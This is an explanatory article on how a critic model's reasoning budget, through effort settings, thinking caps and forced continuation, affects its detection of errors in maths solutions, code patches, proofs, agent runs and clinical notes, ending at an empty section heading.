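# How a critic model's reasoning budget affects its detection of errors

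## What a critic model does and how its accuracy is scored

A critic model is a language model that checks a worked answer to a problem for errors and, in many uses, identifies where they are. Researchers also call it a verifier, a judge or an evaluator. Most critics are general-purpose language models prompted to critique an answer. Process reward models do a similar job, but developers train them to score every step of a solution without writing out any reasoning. A critic can reason at length before it gives a verdict, so its accuracy may depend on how much reasoning its operator allows.

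*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how critics are used in language model development to filter flawed reasoning out of training data, supply reward signals during reinforcement learning and help developers diagnose what a model gets wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers scientific discovery, where AI systems can produce candidate proofs faster than human experts can read them, and a critic has to decide which ones deserve an expert's time.

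### The task, on a four-step example

Take an invented problem. A van drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns over the same road at 40 km/h; what is its average speed for the whole trip? A model offers this solution:

1. The outward drive takes 120 ÷ 60 = 2 hours.
2. The return drive takes 120 ÷ 40 = 4 hours.
3. The whole trip takes 2 + 4 = 6 hours.
4. The van covers 240 km in 6 hours, so its average speed is 40 km/h.

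Step 2 is wrong because 120 ÷ 40 is 3, so the trip takes 5 hours and the average speed is 48 km/h. The critic receives the problem and the numbered steps, normally without the right answer. For a step-level verdict, it must output the number of the first wrong step, here "2", or an agreed value such as −1 if the solution has no error. For a whole-solution verdict, it need only answer "incorrect".

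The whole-solution verdict is easier to get right because a critic can reach it through faulty reasoning. For example, a critic might mark steps 1 to 3 correct and step 4 wrong because it mistakenly calculates the average speed as the mean of 60 and 40. Its whole-solution verdict would be correct, but its step-level verdict would be wrong, and anyone following its advice would change the wrong line.

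Benchmarks usually ask only for the first wrong step, because reasonable graders could disagree about whether to count steps like 3 and 4, which do sound arithmetic on a false number, as errors. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) have graders mark every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong, so steps 2, 3 and 4 would all fail. A critic can then earn much of its score on the later steps without having found the first error. *Hard2Verify* therefore tests judging each step and finding the first error separately. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools, the best critic, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time.

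### ProcessBench and its F1 score

The standard test of step-level verdicts in mathematics is *ProcessBench*, from Alibaba's Qwen group (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; peer-reviewed version, 2025). It contains 3,400 solutions with human labels. Twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions to problems from four existing collections, which range from grade-school sums to olympiad questions. The critic must name the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications that affect whether the solution holds.

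| Source of the problems | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Solutions with a right final answer that contain a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 207 | 193 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 594 | 406 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 759 | 241 | 51.8% |

The last column shows why a critic is needed even for problems with known answers. On Omni-MATH, about half the solutions that reach the right answer contain a faulty step, which a check of the final answer would miss.

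Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed, and it discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three did. Agreement was harder to reach on hard problems. Among the solutions the team kept, the first three annotators were unanimous on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Zheng and colleagues concede that some labels may be wrong, so a critic that disagrees with the benchmark on an olympiad problem is not always wrong.

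A critic's score comes from two accuracies. The first is its accuracy on flawed solutions, the share in which it names exactly the right step. The second is its accuracy on correct solutions, the share it passes as free of error. ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on correct) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies)

A critic that is right on 80% of flawed solutions and 60% of correct ones has an F1 of 2 × 80 × 60 ÷ 140 = 68.6, compared with an ordinary average of 70. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it falls further below the ordinary average as they move apart. A critic that objected to everything would have an accuracy of zero on correct solutions and therefore an F1 of zero. Zheng and colleagues compute F1 for each of the four sources and average the results. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026)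 still uses this definition. Most statistics textbooks define F1 as a combination of precision and recall, so Pandit and colleagues call this version "Balanced F1".

The same information is easier to reason about as two rates. The detection rate is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic finds the error, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions, or of correct steps, that the critic calls wrong. The critic in the example has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. To count as finding the error, a critic must name the faulty step if its verdict is step-level, but only has to reject the solution if its verdict covers the whole solution. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which verdict the experimenters scored.

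### What a single score can hide

If the two accuracies in the example were swapped, to 60% on flawed solutions and 80% on correct ones, the F1 would still be 68.6, but the critic would behave very differently in use. On 1,000 solutions, 100 of them flawed, the first critic would find 80 of the errors and raise 360 false alarms, while the second would find 60 and raise 180. Whether finding 20 more errors is worth 180 more false alarms depends on how much harm a missed error does and who has to deal with the alarms, and F1 accounts for neither.

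In Zheng and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B both score 46.7 on the OlympiadBench solutions, with different error rates. Llama-3.1-70B finds the first wrong step in 35.1% of flawed solutions and marks 30.1% of correct ones as wrong, while Llama-3.3-70B finds it in 31.0% and marks 5.9% of correct ones as wrong. Opposite failures can also produce similar very low scores. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B scores 1.6 because it marks more than 99% of correct solutions as wrong, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scores 1.8 because it marks almost no solutions as wrong and locates fewer than 1% of the errors.

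Llama-3.1-8B locates 32.0% of the errors on Omni-MATH even though it cannot tell good work from bad, but some of that is luck. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a rule using only a step's position, not its content, can find the first wrong step in about 19% of the flawed GSM8K and MATH solutions and 22.5% of the Omni-MATH ones. A step-level detection rate near 20% on these solutions is therefore not evidence that a critic can detect errors.

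Flagging too much also lowers a critic's score on flawed solutions, because a critic that objects to a sound step 1 gets no credit for the real error in step 2. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens on 3,595 human-labelled solutions to science and logic problems. With its thinking mode off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) named a step before the true first error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions and overlooked the true error in only 18.1%. Its low detection rate on that benchmark therefore comes mostly from flagging sound steps, though a reader who saw only the rate would probably assume it overlooked errors.

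### Converting between naming conventions

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing in this literature because papers differ on which case is positive. Nie and colleagues count a valid solution as positive, as do Pandit and colleagues, so their "true negative rate" is the detection rate, and a "false negative" is a valid solution that the critic rejected. Wang and colleagues count an error as positive, so their "recall" is the detection rate, measured over steps.

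| What the critic does | Term used here | Name if a valid solution is positive | Name if an error is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the error in a flawed solution | Detection rate | True negative rate | True positive rate, or recall |
| Overlooks the error | Miss rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| Objects to a correct solution | False-alarm rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
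| Accepts a correct solution | Remainder of the false-alarm rate | True positive rate | True negative rate, or specificity |

Papers define "false positive" and "false negative" differently, and confusing the definitions can reverse a finding. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests critics on advanced proofs, reports 95 false negatives for GPT-5.5 at a very high effort setting. These are valid proofs that the model rejected, 98.9% of them because it marked too strictly. A reader who took "false negative" to mean a missed error would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 is too lenient. Sun and colleagues apply both terms only to flawed solutions. Their false positive is an objection raised too early, and their false negative is a failure to notice the first error on reaching it. Neither rate can be used as the false-alarm rate on correct solutions.

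Nie and colleagues aim for the highest true negative rate subject to a cap on the false negative rate. In the terms used here, the critic should detect as many flawed solutions as possible while keeping its false-alarm rate under a fixed limit, for instance 5%. Valid proofs are rare in their setting, so each false alarm may lead them to miss a discovery.

### How well current critics do

When ProcessBench appeared in 2024, the best critic on it was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, with an average F1 of 87.9. GPT-4o, which answers without a long thinking phase, scored 61.9. Sun and colleagues later tested 2026 models on the same solutions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4 with thinking on, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1. Both scores are lower than o1-mini's, but this is weak evidence that o1-mini was the better critic, because the two teams ran their tests separately and used different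 prompts.

Harder problems separate critics more clearly. *Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions, with 1,860 graded steps, that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof and have no short answer to check. Llama-3.3-70B's score for finding the first error falls from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues traced such drops to a low detection rate, because weaker critics accept nearly every step. GPT-5, the strongest critic they tested, scored 89.5 on whole-solution verdicts, 85.8 on labelling every step and 69.7 on naming the first wrong one. The wording of the request also affects scores. When GPT-5 had to label each step and the researchers read the first error off its labels, its first-error score rose to 75.7. The same change cut the score of a weaker critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2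 to 33.6.

Wang and colleagues tested 2026 models on *Hard2Verify* and scored them only on how they labelled each step. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 with their prompt and 85.3 with the benchmark's original prompt, level with GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 came next at 73.7. Because the benchmark has only 200 solutions, the 95% margin on a single model's score is about 3 to 7 points, so small differences deserve little weight.

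| Benchmark | What the score measures | Critic | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | F1, first wrong step or none | o1-mini | 87.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| ProcessBench | F1, first wrong step or none | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| ProcessBench | F1, first wrong step or none | GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| LSR-Ben (science and logic) | F1, first wrong step or none | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | Sun and colleagues |
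| LSR-Ben (science and logic) | F1, first wrong step or none | GPT-5.5 | 58.9 | Sun and colleagues |
| Hard2Verify | Balanced F1, first wrong step or none | GPT-5 | 69.7 | Pandit and colleagues |
| Hard2Verify | Balanced F1, label for every step | GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Hard2Verify | Balanced F1, label for every step | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | Wang and colleagues |

The same models score about 20 points lower outside mathematics, as the LSR-Ben rows show. Most experiments on critics use mathematics, where critics do best.

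### The reasoning budget

The reasoning budget is the total reasoning compute used to judge one solution, whether in one critique or several. It is usually measured in thinking tokens, the words and word fragments that a reasoning model produces before its answer.

An operator can increase a critic's reasoning budget by choosing a higher effort setting, a developer control with levels such as low, medium and high that changes how much a model works without fixing a token count. If there is a thinking cap, a token limit at which the critic must stop thinking and give its verdict, the operator can raise it. Forced continuation adds a phrase such as "Let me double check" when the critic is about to stop, so that it keeps thinking. A per-step critique assesses each step of the solution separately. Nie and colleagues use one stage to propose possible errors and a second to check each proposal.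 An operator can also collect many independent critiques of the same solution and combine them by majority vote, which keeps the most common verdict, or by an any-objection rule, which rejects the solution if any critique or step check reports an error.

The models in the table above were scored with different reasoning budgets. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash at "high". Zheng and colleagues used one critique per solution from o1-mini, but the majority verdict of eight from each open model. Extra thinking also helps some models more than others. On ProcessBench, turning on thinking mode raised GPT-5.5's score by 7.4 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 1.0.

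## Effort settings: what low, medium and high change

Anthropic says that the effort setting for its Claude models affects everything a model produces: its thinking, its calls to tools such as a command line, and the text of its answer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes that Anthropic also says effort is not a strict token budget. A critic at high effort may think briefly about one solution and at length about the next, and at low effort a Claude model can skip thinking on a problem it judges simple.

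Developers define the effort levels themselves, so "medium" on one model may not mean the same amount of work as "medium" on another. Claude Opus 5.5 has five levels and defaults to medium, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high, and Anthropic warns that levels can be calibrated differently between models. Comparing two levels of one model is fair, but running two models at the same level doesn't ensure that they do equal amounts of reasoning.

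Raising the effort setting does not always make a model think longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of short reasoning problem. On arithmetic, the average length of the thinking hardly changed between low and high. It changed more on problems that took more thinking to begin with, but still far less than it varied between kinds of problem. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training largely determines how much thinking each problem receives. This is only indirect evidence about critics, because the models solved problems rather than judging solutions. But it means that an experiment which finds no benefit from more effort should also show that the model thought more.

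### Code review at three effort levels

Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review the same 90 patches, each a proposed code change meant to fix a reported bug, at low, medium and high effort. Moving from medium to high effort increased output on 91% of the patches for Opus, 98% for Sonnet and 97% for Haiku. The median number of tool calls also rose from 4 to 7.5 for Haiku, the smallest model, but stayed at 4 for Opus.

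AI agents had written the patches for Django, a Python web framework, and every patch had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents. The researchers labelled the patches with SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests that another team derived from the official fixes, and then corrected 11 labels using written rules. That left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. The sample is deliberately hard because it excludes any error that the ordinary tests would catch.

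Each model reviewed each patch once at each effort level, for a total of 810 reviews. The critic received the bug report and the patched code. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used to produce the labels. It then accepted or rejected the patch as a whole, and the main results are based on these verdicts.

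| Critic | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Miss rate | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Median thinking tokens | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 67% | 2 | 216 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 47% | 2 | 598 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 45% | 2 | 1,068 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 65% | 2 | 303 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 | 60% | 3 | 372.5 | $0.027 |
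| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 49% | 3 | 699 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 78% | 2 | 756 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 | 64% | 7 | 1,268.5 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 51% | 4 | 4,063 | $0.008 |

All three models missed fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted 1 that it had caught. Haiku gained 16 and lost 1, and Sonnet gained 12 and lost 3. Chance would rarely produce the results for Opus and Haiku, but Sonnet's narrowly failed the main statistical test once the researchers corrected for running several tests.

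Only Opus's gains levelled off at medium effort. It caught 11 more wrong patches at medium than at low, and only 1 more at high than at medium. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that medium would be good enough if its miss rate was no more than 15 percentage points above the rate at high. Opus's miss rate was 1.8 points higher at medium, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 10.8 points higher, so medium passed. Sonnet caught 3 more patches at medium than at low and another 6 at high, while Haiku gained 8 and then 7. The intervals for Sonnet and Haiku extend to miss rates 23 and 27 points higher at medium than at high.

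Each additional wrong patch caught also cost more at higher effort. For Opus, the cost was $0.41 going from low to medium effort and $2.30 going from medium to high. For Haiku, it was 1.6 cents and 5.3 cents. Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches for about 8% of the price of Opus at medium, which caught 29. The sample is too small to show whether the two are equally good, and Haiku raised twice as many false alarms and sometimes returned a verdict that the software could not read. Still, anyone with a fixed budget could reasonably try a small model at high effort before a large one at low effort, because Opus at low effort cost more than five times as much per review as Haiku at high and caught only 18 wrong patches.

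### Better judgement or more objections

A lower miss rate means little if the critic is just rejecting more patches. Opus caught more wrong patches at higher effort while rejecting the same number of correct ones at every level. From low to medium effort, Haiku caught 8 more wrong patches but also rejected 5 more correct ones. The average of its detection rate and its accuracy on correct patches barely moved, from 58.1% to 58.2%, so medium effort mostly made Haiku more likely to reject patches. At high effort it caught 7 more and raised 3 fewer false alarms, which lifted the average to 68.8%.

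The low false-alarm rate at low effort probably also overstates how well the critics recognize correct patches. Opus skipped thinking in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and accepted the patch every time. Six of those patches were wrong and 12 were correct. The 12 correct ones count as reviews without a false alarm, although Opus did not check them.

None of the effort comparisons in this section scored critics on whether they named the first wrong step. Shen and colleagues came closest by coding the reason given in each rejection. Across all settings, 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches named the defect that the failing test checks, 23 named it in part and 36 named something else. Of the 11 rejections that Opus gained at medium effort, 9 named the defect, 1 named it in part and 1 named something else. Of the 8 that Haiku gained at medium, 3 named the defect and 5 named something else.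 Medium effort therefore looked better for Haiku when judged by its whole-solution verdicts than by the content of its reviews. Some of the objections that named something else may have been valid, because a patch can have more than one fault.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the tested defect in their written feedback. Extra effort may therefore work partly by changing how much weight critics give to faults they have already noticed. The coding of the reviews cannot separate this effect from critics finding more faults. Two Claude models coded the reviews, a third run of Claude settled their disagreements, and no person checked the codes.

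### How far the disputed labels weaken the result

The stricter tests may check behaviour that the bug reports don't require. Of the 55 wrong patches, 3 fail no test, and the researchers had labelled them wrong after comparing them with the official fix. For the other 52, Claude Opus 5.5 judged after the experiment whether the report required the behaviour that the failing test checks. It found a clear requirement for only 6, no requirement for 32 and an unclear case for 14. A critic that accepts one of those 32 patches may be right.

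Most of the benefit of effort came on the 32 disputed patches. Opus rejected 8 of them at low effort and 15 at high. Among the other 23 wrong patches, it rejected 10 at low and 15 at high. If all 32 disputed patches are acceptable, Opus made five more correct rejections at high effort than at low, and seven more false alarms. That assumption is probably too harsh, since a patch can break something that the bug report never mentions. But without the disputed patches, the improvement from low to high effort is no longer statistically significant in the study's test for any of the three models.

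The finding that Opus levels off at medium effort is more robust than the finding that high effort beats low. Under the labels the researchers set in advance, before their corrections, Opus missed 55% of wrong patches at both medium and high effort and raised one more false alarm at high.

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses for Opus before the reviews began, but chose those for Sonnet and Haiku after seeing those models' data. All 90 patches come from one public project, and Opus seems to remember much of it. Given only the text of the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the lines changed in the official fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the reports. At every effort level, it accepted wrong patches more often when it could recall the whole fix. Its performance on private code could therefore differ.

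Two of the three authors also have a commercial interest. Zax Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system in which an AI reviewer checks code before release, and Hanling Zhang belongs to the same organisation. An AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. The results do little to promote such a product, since every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, and the researchers published their data and analysis code.

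### Grading olympiad proofs against a reference solution

Critics that grade proofs show a sharper contrast between models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 candidate proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems. Human experts had graded every proof from 0 to 7. The critic read the problem, a reference solution and the candidate proof, then gave a score. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass. Grayzel measured how often the critic and the human agreed on pass or fail, so the verdict again covers the whole solution.

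Agreement combines two kinds of error, passing a bad proof and failing a good one, in one number. Because most of the proofs fail, a critic that failed all of Grayzel's 200 validation proofs would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time, so scores in the eighties are less impressive than they look.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human graders on 84.0% of those proofs at both its default setting and high effort. Ten individual decisions changed, but the gains and losses cancelled out. High effort increased reasoning from about 2,400 to about 10,400 tokens per proof, so the unchanged agreement cannot be due to the setting having no effect. It also raised the cost of grading the 200 proofs from $7.07 to $28.61.

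GPT-OSS-120B did improve with more effort. On a separate sample of 200 proofs that Grayzel used for exploration, its agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at "xhigh". The benchmark's counts imply that failing every proof in that sample would have scored about 69%, so at minimal effort the model did little better than that. The 12-point gain is also larger than the model's usual variation between runs. Four runs at xhigh on the validation sample ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%.

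This result seems to conflict with the small effect that Hu and Wang found in the same model. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a short sum needs little reasoning at any setting, while a long proof can contain an error that only careful checking will find. The meaning of the level names is also uncertain. Hu and Wang list only low, medium and high for GPT-OSS, and Grayzel used the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts and may convert "minimal" and "xhigh" to the nearest available levels.

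Even at xhigh, GPT-OSS-120B graded 200 proofs for $0.32, less than a twentieth of Gemini's price at its default setting. Extra effort was nearly free for GPT-OSS-120B, which needed it, but expensive for Gemini, which did not. Grayzel also tried combining several cheap critics by vote, which a later section covers.

### Judging the work of computer-using agents

Judging whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer is less definite than either of those tests, because the critic must work from a record of what happened. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *LSR-Ben*, collected 1,019 such records from web, mobile, Windows and Ubuntu systems. Three people labelled each record independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The critic had no tools and had to judge whether the agent had succeeded from the last five screenshots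 and the agent's written thoughts and actions.

GPT-5.5 was correct on 88.99% of the records at medium effort, 89.50% at high and 90.36% at xhigh. The total gain is about 14 records out of 1,019, which could easily be chance. When the researchers ran the same critics repeatedly on the same records with some randomness in the output, 6% to 9% of individual verdicts changed, although overall accuracy was stable.

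They also compared two thinking settings for each of four other models. The percentage-point gains in accuracy on the whole-run verdict appear below, beside the full GPT-5.5 range.

| Critic | Lower setting | Higher setting | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking off | Thinking on | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Thinking off | Thinking on | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | xhigh | max | 0.59 |
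| Claude Opus 4.6 | xhigh | max | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | xhigh | 1.37 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that extra thinking makes up for the limits of weak critics and does little for the strongest. The two Qwen models support this, since both went from no thinking to thinking and the weaker one gained more. The comparison with the Claude models is less fair because they started at xhigh, near the top of their range, and so had less room to improve whatever their ability. GPT-5.5 is among the strongest critics on the benchmark, yet over a wider range of settings it gained more than Qwen3.5-397B did. Its larger step-level gain on ProcessBench, mentioned earlier, came from turning thinking on, so it doesn't show what changes between medium and high.

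### Checking clinical notes for missing facts

In the clinical study by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the value of effort depended on the prompt. The study looks at AI tools that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. A critic reads the transcript and the note and looks for mistakes. The study focuses mainly on omissions, which are facts that came up in the consultation but are missing from the note.

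The researchers built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The critic scored each note separately, and the researchers counted how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, with half credit for a tie. Guessing would score 0.5. This measures how well a critic ranks two notes, but not how many flawed notes it would flag in practice. The test of reasoning effort used 131 omission pairs from 47 consultations, with one model from the GPT family as the critic.

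| Instructions to the critic | No reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the note is accurate and complete | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.670 |
| The same, with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | not run | 0.699 |
| A detailed hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | not run | 0.649 |
| A prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, to list the facts and check each one | 0.546 | not run | 0.669 |

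With the plain instructions, medium effort scored 0.071 higher than no reasoning and high effort scored 0.101 higher, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The gain of 0.029 from medium to high may not be real, because the medium result comes from a single run and three runs of the same prompt without reasoning ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The researchers also raised the answer limit from 1,024 tokens to 12,000 whenever they turned reasoning on, so these results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the higher limit.

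The hand-written prompt gained almost nothing from high effort, while the optimiser's prompt gained 0.123. The optimiser's prompt tells the critic to go through the facts one at a time, and a critic that isn't allowed to reason has no room to do that. An operator who tested this prompt only at the lower setting would have had good reason to discard it. With high effort and a majority vote over three runs, the prompt flagged 32.1% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean notes. Without reasoning, the best result within a 10% false-alarm limit was to flag 10.3% of the notes with an omission and 9.6% of the clean notes.

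More reasoning did not help with every omission. When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the critic's ranking stayed near chance for all four prompts, from 0.495 to 0.546. More effort seemed to help with errors stated outright in the note, such as an altered dose or an invented finding, but that comparison had only 20 pairs. Fox and colleagues got a further improvement by dividing up the work so that the critic checked each fact separately.

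### Why the returns differ between critics

Differences in ability do not neatly explain how much each model gained from higher effort. Among the Claude 5.5 models, Haiku gained 15 catches from low to high effort and Opus gained 12, which is consistent with weaker models benefiting more. But Sonnet, which is between them in size and price, gained only 9. Shen and colleagues reasonably decline to draw a general rule from three models from one developer.

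How much the critic was already thinking seems to matter at least as much. GPT-OSS-120B started from minimal effort, where it barely beat always answering "fail", and gained a lot. Gemini started from a default of about 2,400 tokens per proof and gained nothing. Opus gained most when its median thinking nearly tripled from 216 tokens, and little after that. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about effort if one starts at the bottom of a model's range and the other starts in the middle. Critics also level off at different token counts. Haiku used more thinking tokens at medium than Opus did at high and was still improving.

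Some models decide for themselves how much to think, which should reduce the value of a higher setting. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, takes no manual reasoning budget, so Grayzel could run it only with the amount of thinking it chose. A model that regulates itself well would already think longer about hard solutions, so a higher setting would mainly add thinking on cases it had already settled. This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared a critic with its self-regulation on and off. Opus 5.5 also accepted 6 wrong patches at low effort without thinking, which shows that a model can misjudge which cases are easy.

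A critic with a reference solution can compare the candidate with a correct proof instead of working out the whole argument, so it may need less thinking. Grayzel suggests this as one reason cheap critics kept up with expensive ones, and cites another team's finding that cheap critics trailed by about 10% in accuracy without a reference. GPT-OSS and Gemini both had the reference, so it cannot explain why only GPT-OSS gained from effort. It does make Gemini's flat result a poor guide to critics that must check a proof without one.

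A code reviewer with tools can use extra effort to run the program as well as to think longer. In the Claude study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a concrete input and output or a command with its result. When Opus went from low to medium effort, its median number of test runs rose from 1 to 2, and it made most of its additional catches. At high effort it thought longer but ran no more tests, and it caught almost no additional errors. The researchers did not test whether the extra runs caused the improvement, and harder patches could lead to both more testing and different verdicts. Haiku's later gains came with many more tool calls, though its median number of test runs stayed at 1.

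On OSWorld, another benchmark of computer tasks, Sun and colleagues found that critics' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once the agent's run went past 16 steps. They attribute the fall to the input, because the last five screenshots are often not enough to confirm that a long task is complete. If evidence of an error is missing from both those screenshots and the agent's own account, a critic without tools cannot get it by reasoning at a higher effort setting.

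## Capping thinking and forcing it to continue

An effort setting leaves the model to decide how much it thinks. Operators who run an open model on their own hardware have tighter control because their software can cap the thinking or force it to continue by changing the text during generation. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this budget forcing in *s1*. They wanted the simplest way to make a model improve with more computing time, as OpenAI's o1 had, and they tried budget forcing on a model they had trained on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning.

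### How budget forcing works

A reasoning model writes its thinking, then a special marker that ends the thinking, then its answer. Budget forcing controls when that marker appears. To cap the thinking, the software inserts the marker when the token count reaches a limit, so the model has to answer from what it has worked out so far. To extend the thinking, the software replaces the model's marker with a word such as "Wait", and the model continues from there.

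For a critic, the procedure looks like this:

```
thinking = empty
phrases  = ["Let me double check", "Let's verify again"]

repeat:
    if length(thinking) >= cap:
        leave the loop
    token = the critic's next token
    if token is the end-of-thinking marker:
        if phrases is empty:
            leave the loop
        move the next phrase from phrases to thinking
    else:
        add token to thinking

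add the end-of-thinking marker
add "Verdict:"
read the critic's verdict
```

With no phrases this is only a thinking cap, and with a very high cap it is only forced continuation.

Raising a cap from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens changes only the critiques that would otherwise be cut off at 4,000, while forced continuation lengthens every critique, including those that had already reached the right verdict. Evidence that a higher cap helps therefore does not show that forced continuation helps.

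A cap may also make a critic miss some errors more often than others. Suppose a critic checks the van solution from the first section in order and spends about 300 tokens on each step. With a cap of 400 tokens, it must give a verdict before it finishes checking step 2, where the error is. If it tends to accept what it has not checked, the cap will raise its miss rate, especially on solutions with late errors. In the code-review study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted all 18 patches it reviewed without thinking, which may be a sign of this tendency.

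Researchers have since modified both the cap and the forced continuation. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a softer cap. When the model has used about 95% of its budget, the software starts to make a line break and the end marker more likely, and it forces the end only at the limit. This gives the model a chance to finish its thought. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a special token whose numerical representation the researchers trained for the purpose. The trained token beat "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit where "Wait" did not help. The choice of phrase therefore probably matters less than whether extra thinking helps the model on the task.

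Muennighoff and colleagues tested budget forcing on problem solving. It raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, which means the model solved two more of the 30 problems. Accuracy levelled off after about six uses of "Wait", and the model began to repeat itself.

### Making a critic check again

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested forced continuation on critics, using 200 problems from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. It compared an ordinary open reasoning model with ThinkPRM, a version of the same model that the researchers had fine-tuned as a critic. Each critic wrote a critique and then went through up to three more rounds of checking. Before each extra round, the software added a phrase, first "Let me double check", then "Let's verify again" and finally "Did I miss something?". The phrases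 varied because repeating one made the model repeat its previous round. Both critics received the same phrases. The researchers did little to optimise them and warn that the wording may affect the results.

The ordinary model's F1 fell after about 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM made better use of the extra thinking and beat the ordinary model by 7.2% at the same token budget. It also scored 15 F1 points higher than a 14-billion-parameter process reward model, which writes no reasoning and so cannot benefit from a longer budget.

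These scores appear to cover whole-solution verdicts, since the critics went through the steps but their final output was a yes or no on whether the solution was correct. The F1 also seems to differ from the one Zheng and colleagues defined for ProcessBench. A critic that flipped a coin for each verdict would score 50 on ProcessBench F1, but Khalifa and colleagues report 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH for random guessing. Those figures are close to what a coin flip would score on the textbook F1 if a correct solution counts as the positive case. Their scores therefore can't be compared with those in the first section.

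The sample is small for this kind of score. About a quarter of the Omni-MATH solutions are correct, so a random 200 would include roughly 48 correct ones. Rejecting five more of those would lower the critic's acceptance rate for correct solutions by about 10 percentage points. Khalifa and colleagues report only F1 for the forced rounds, so it is also unclear whether the ordinary model's F1 fell because it missed more errors, rejected more correct solutions or failed to give a verdict.

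### What the fine-tuning changed

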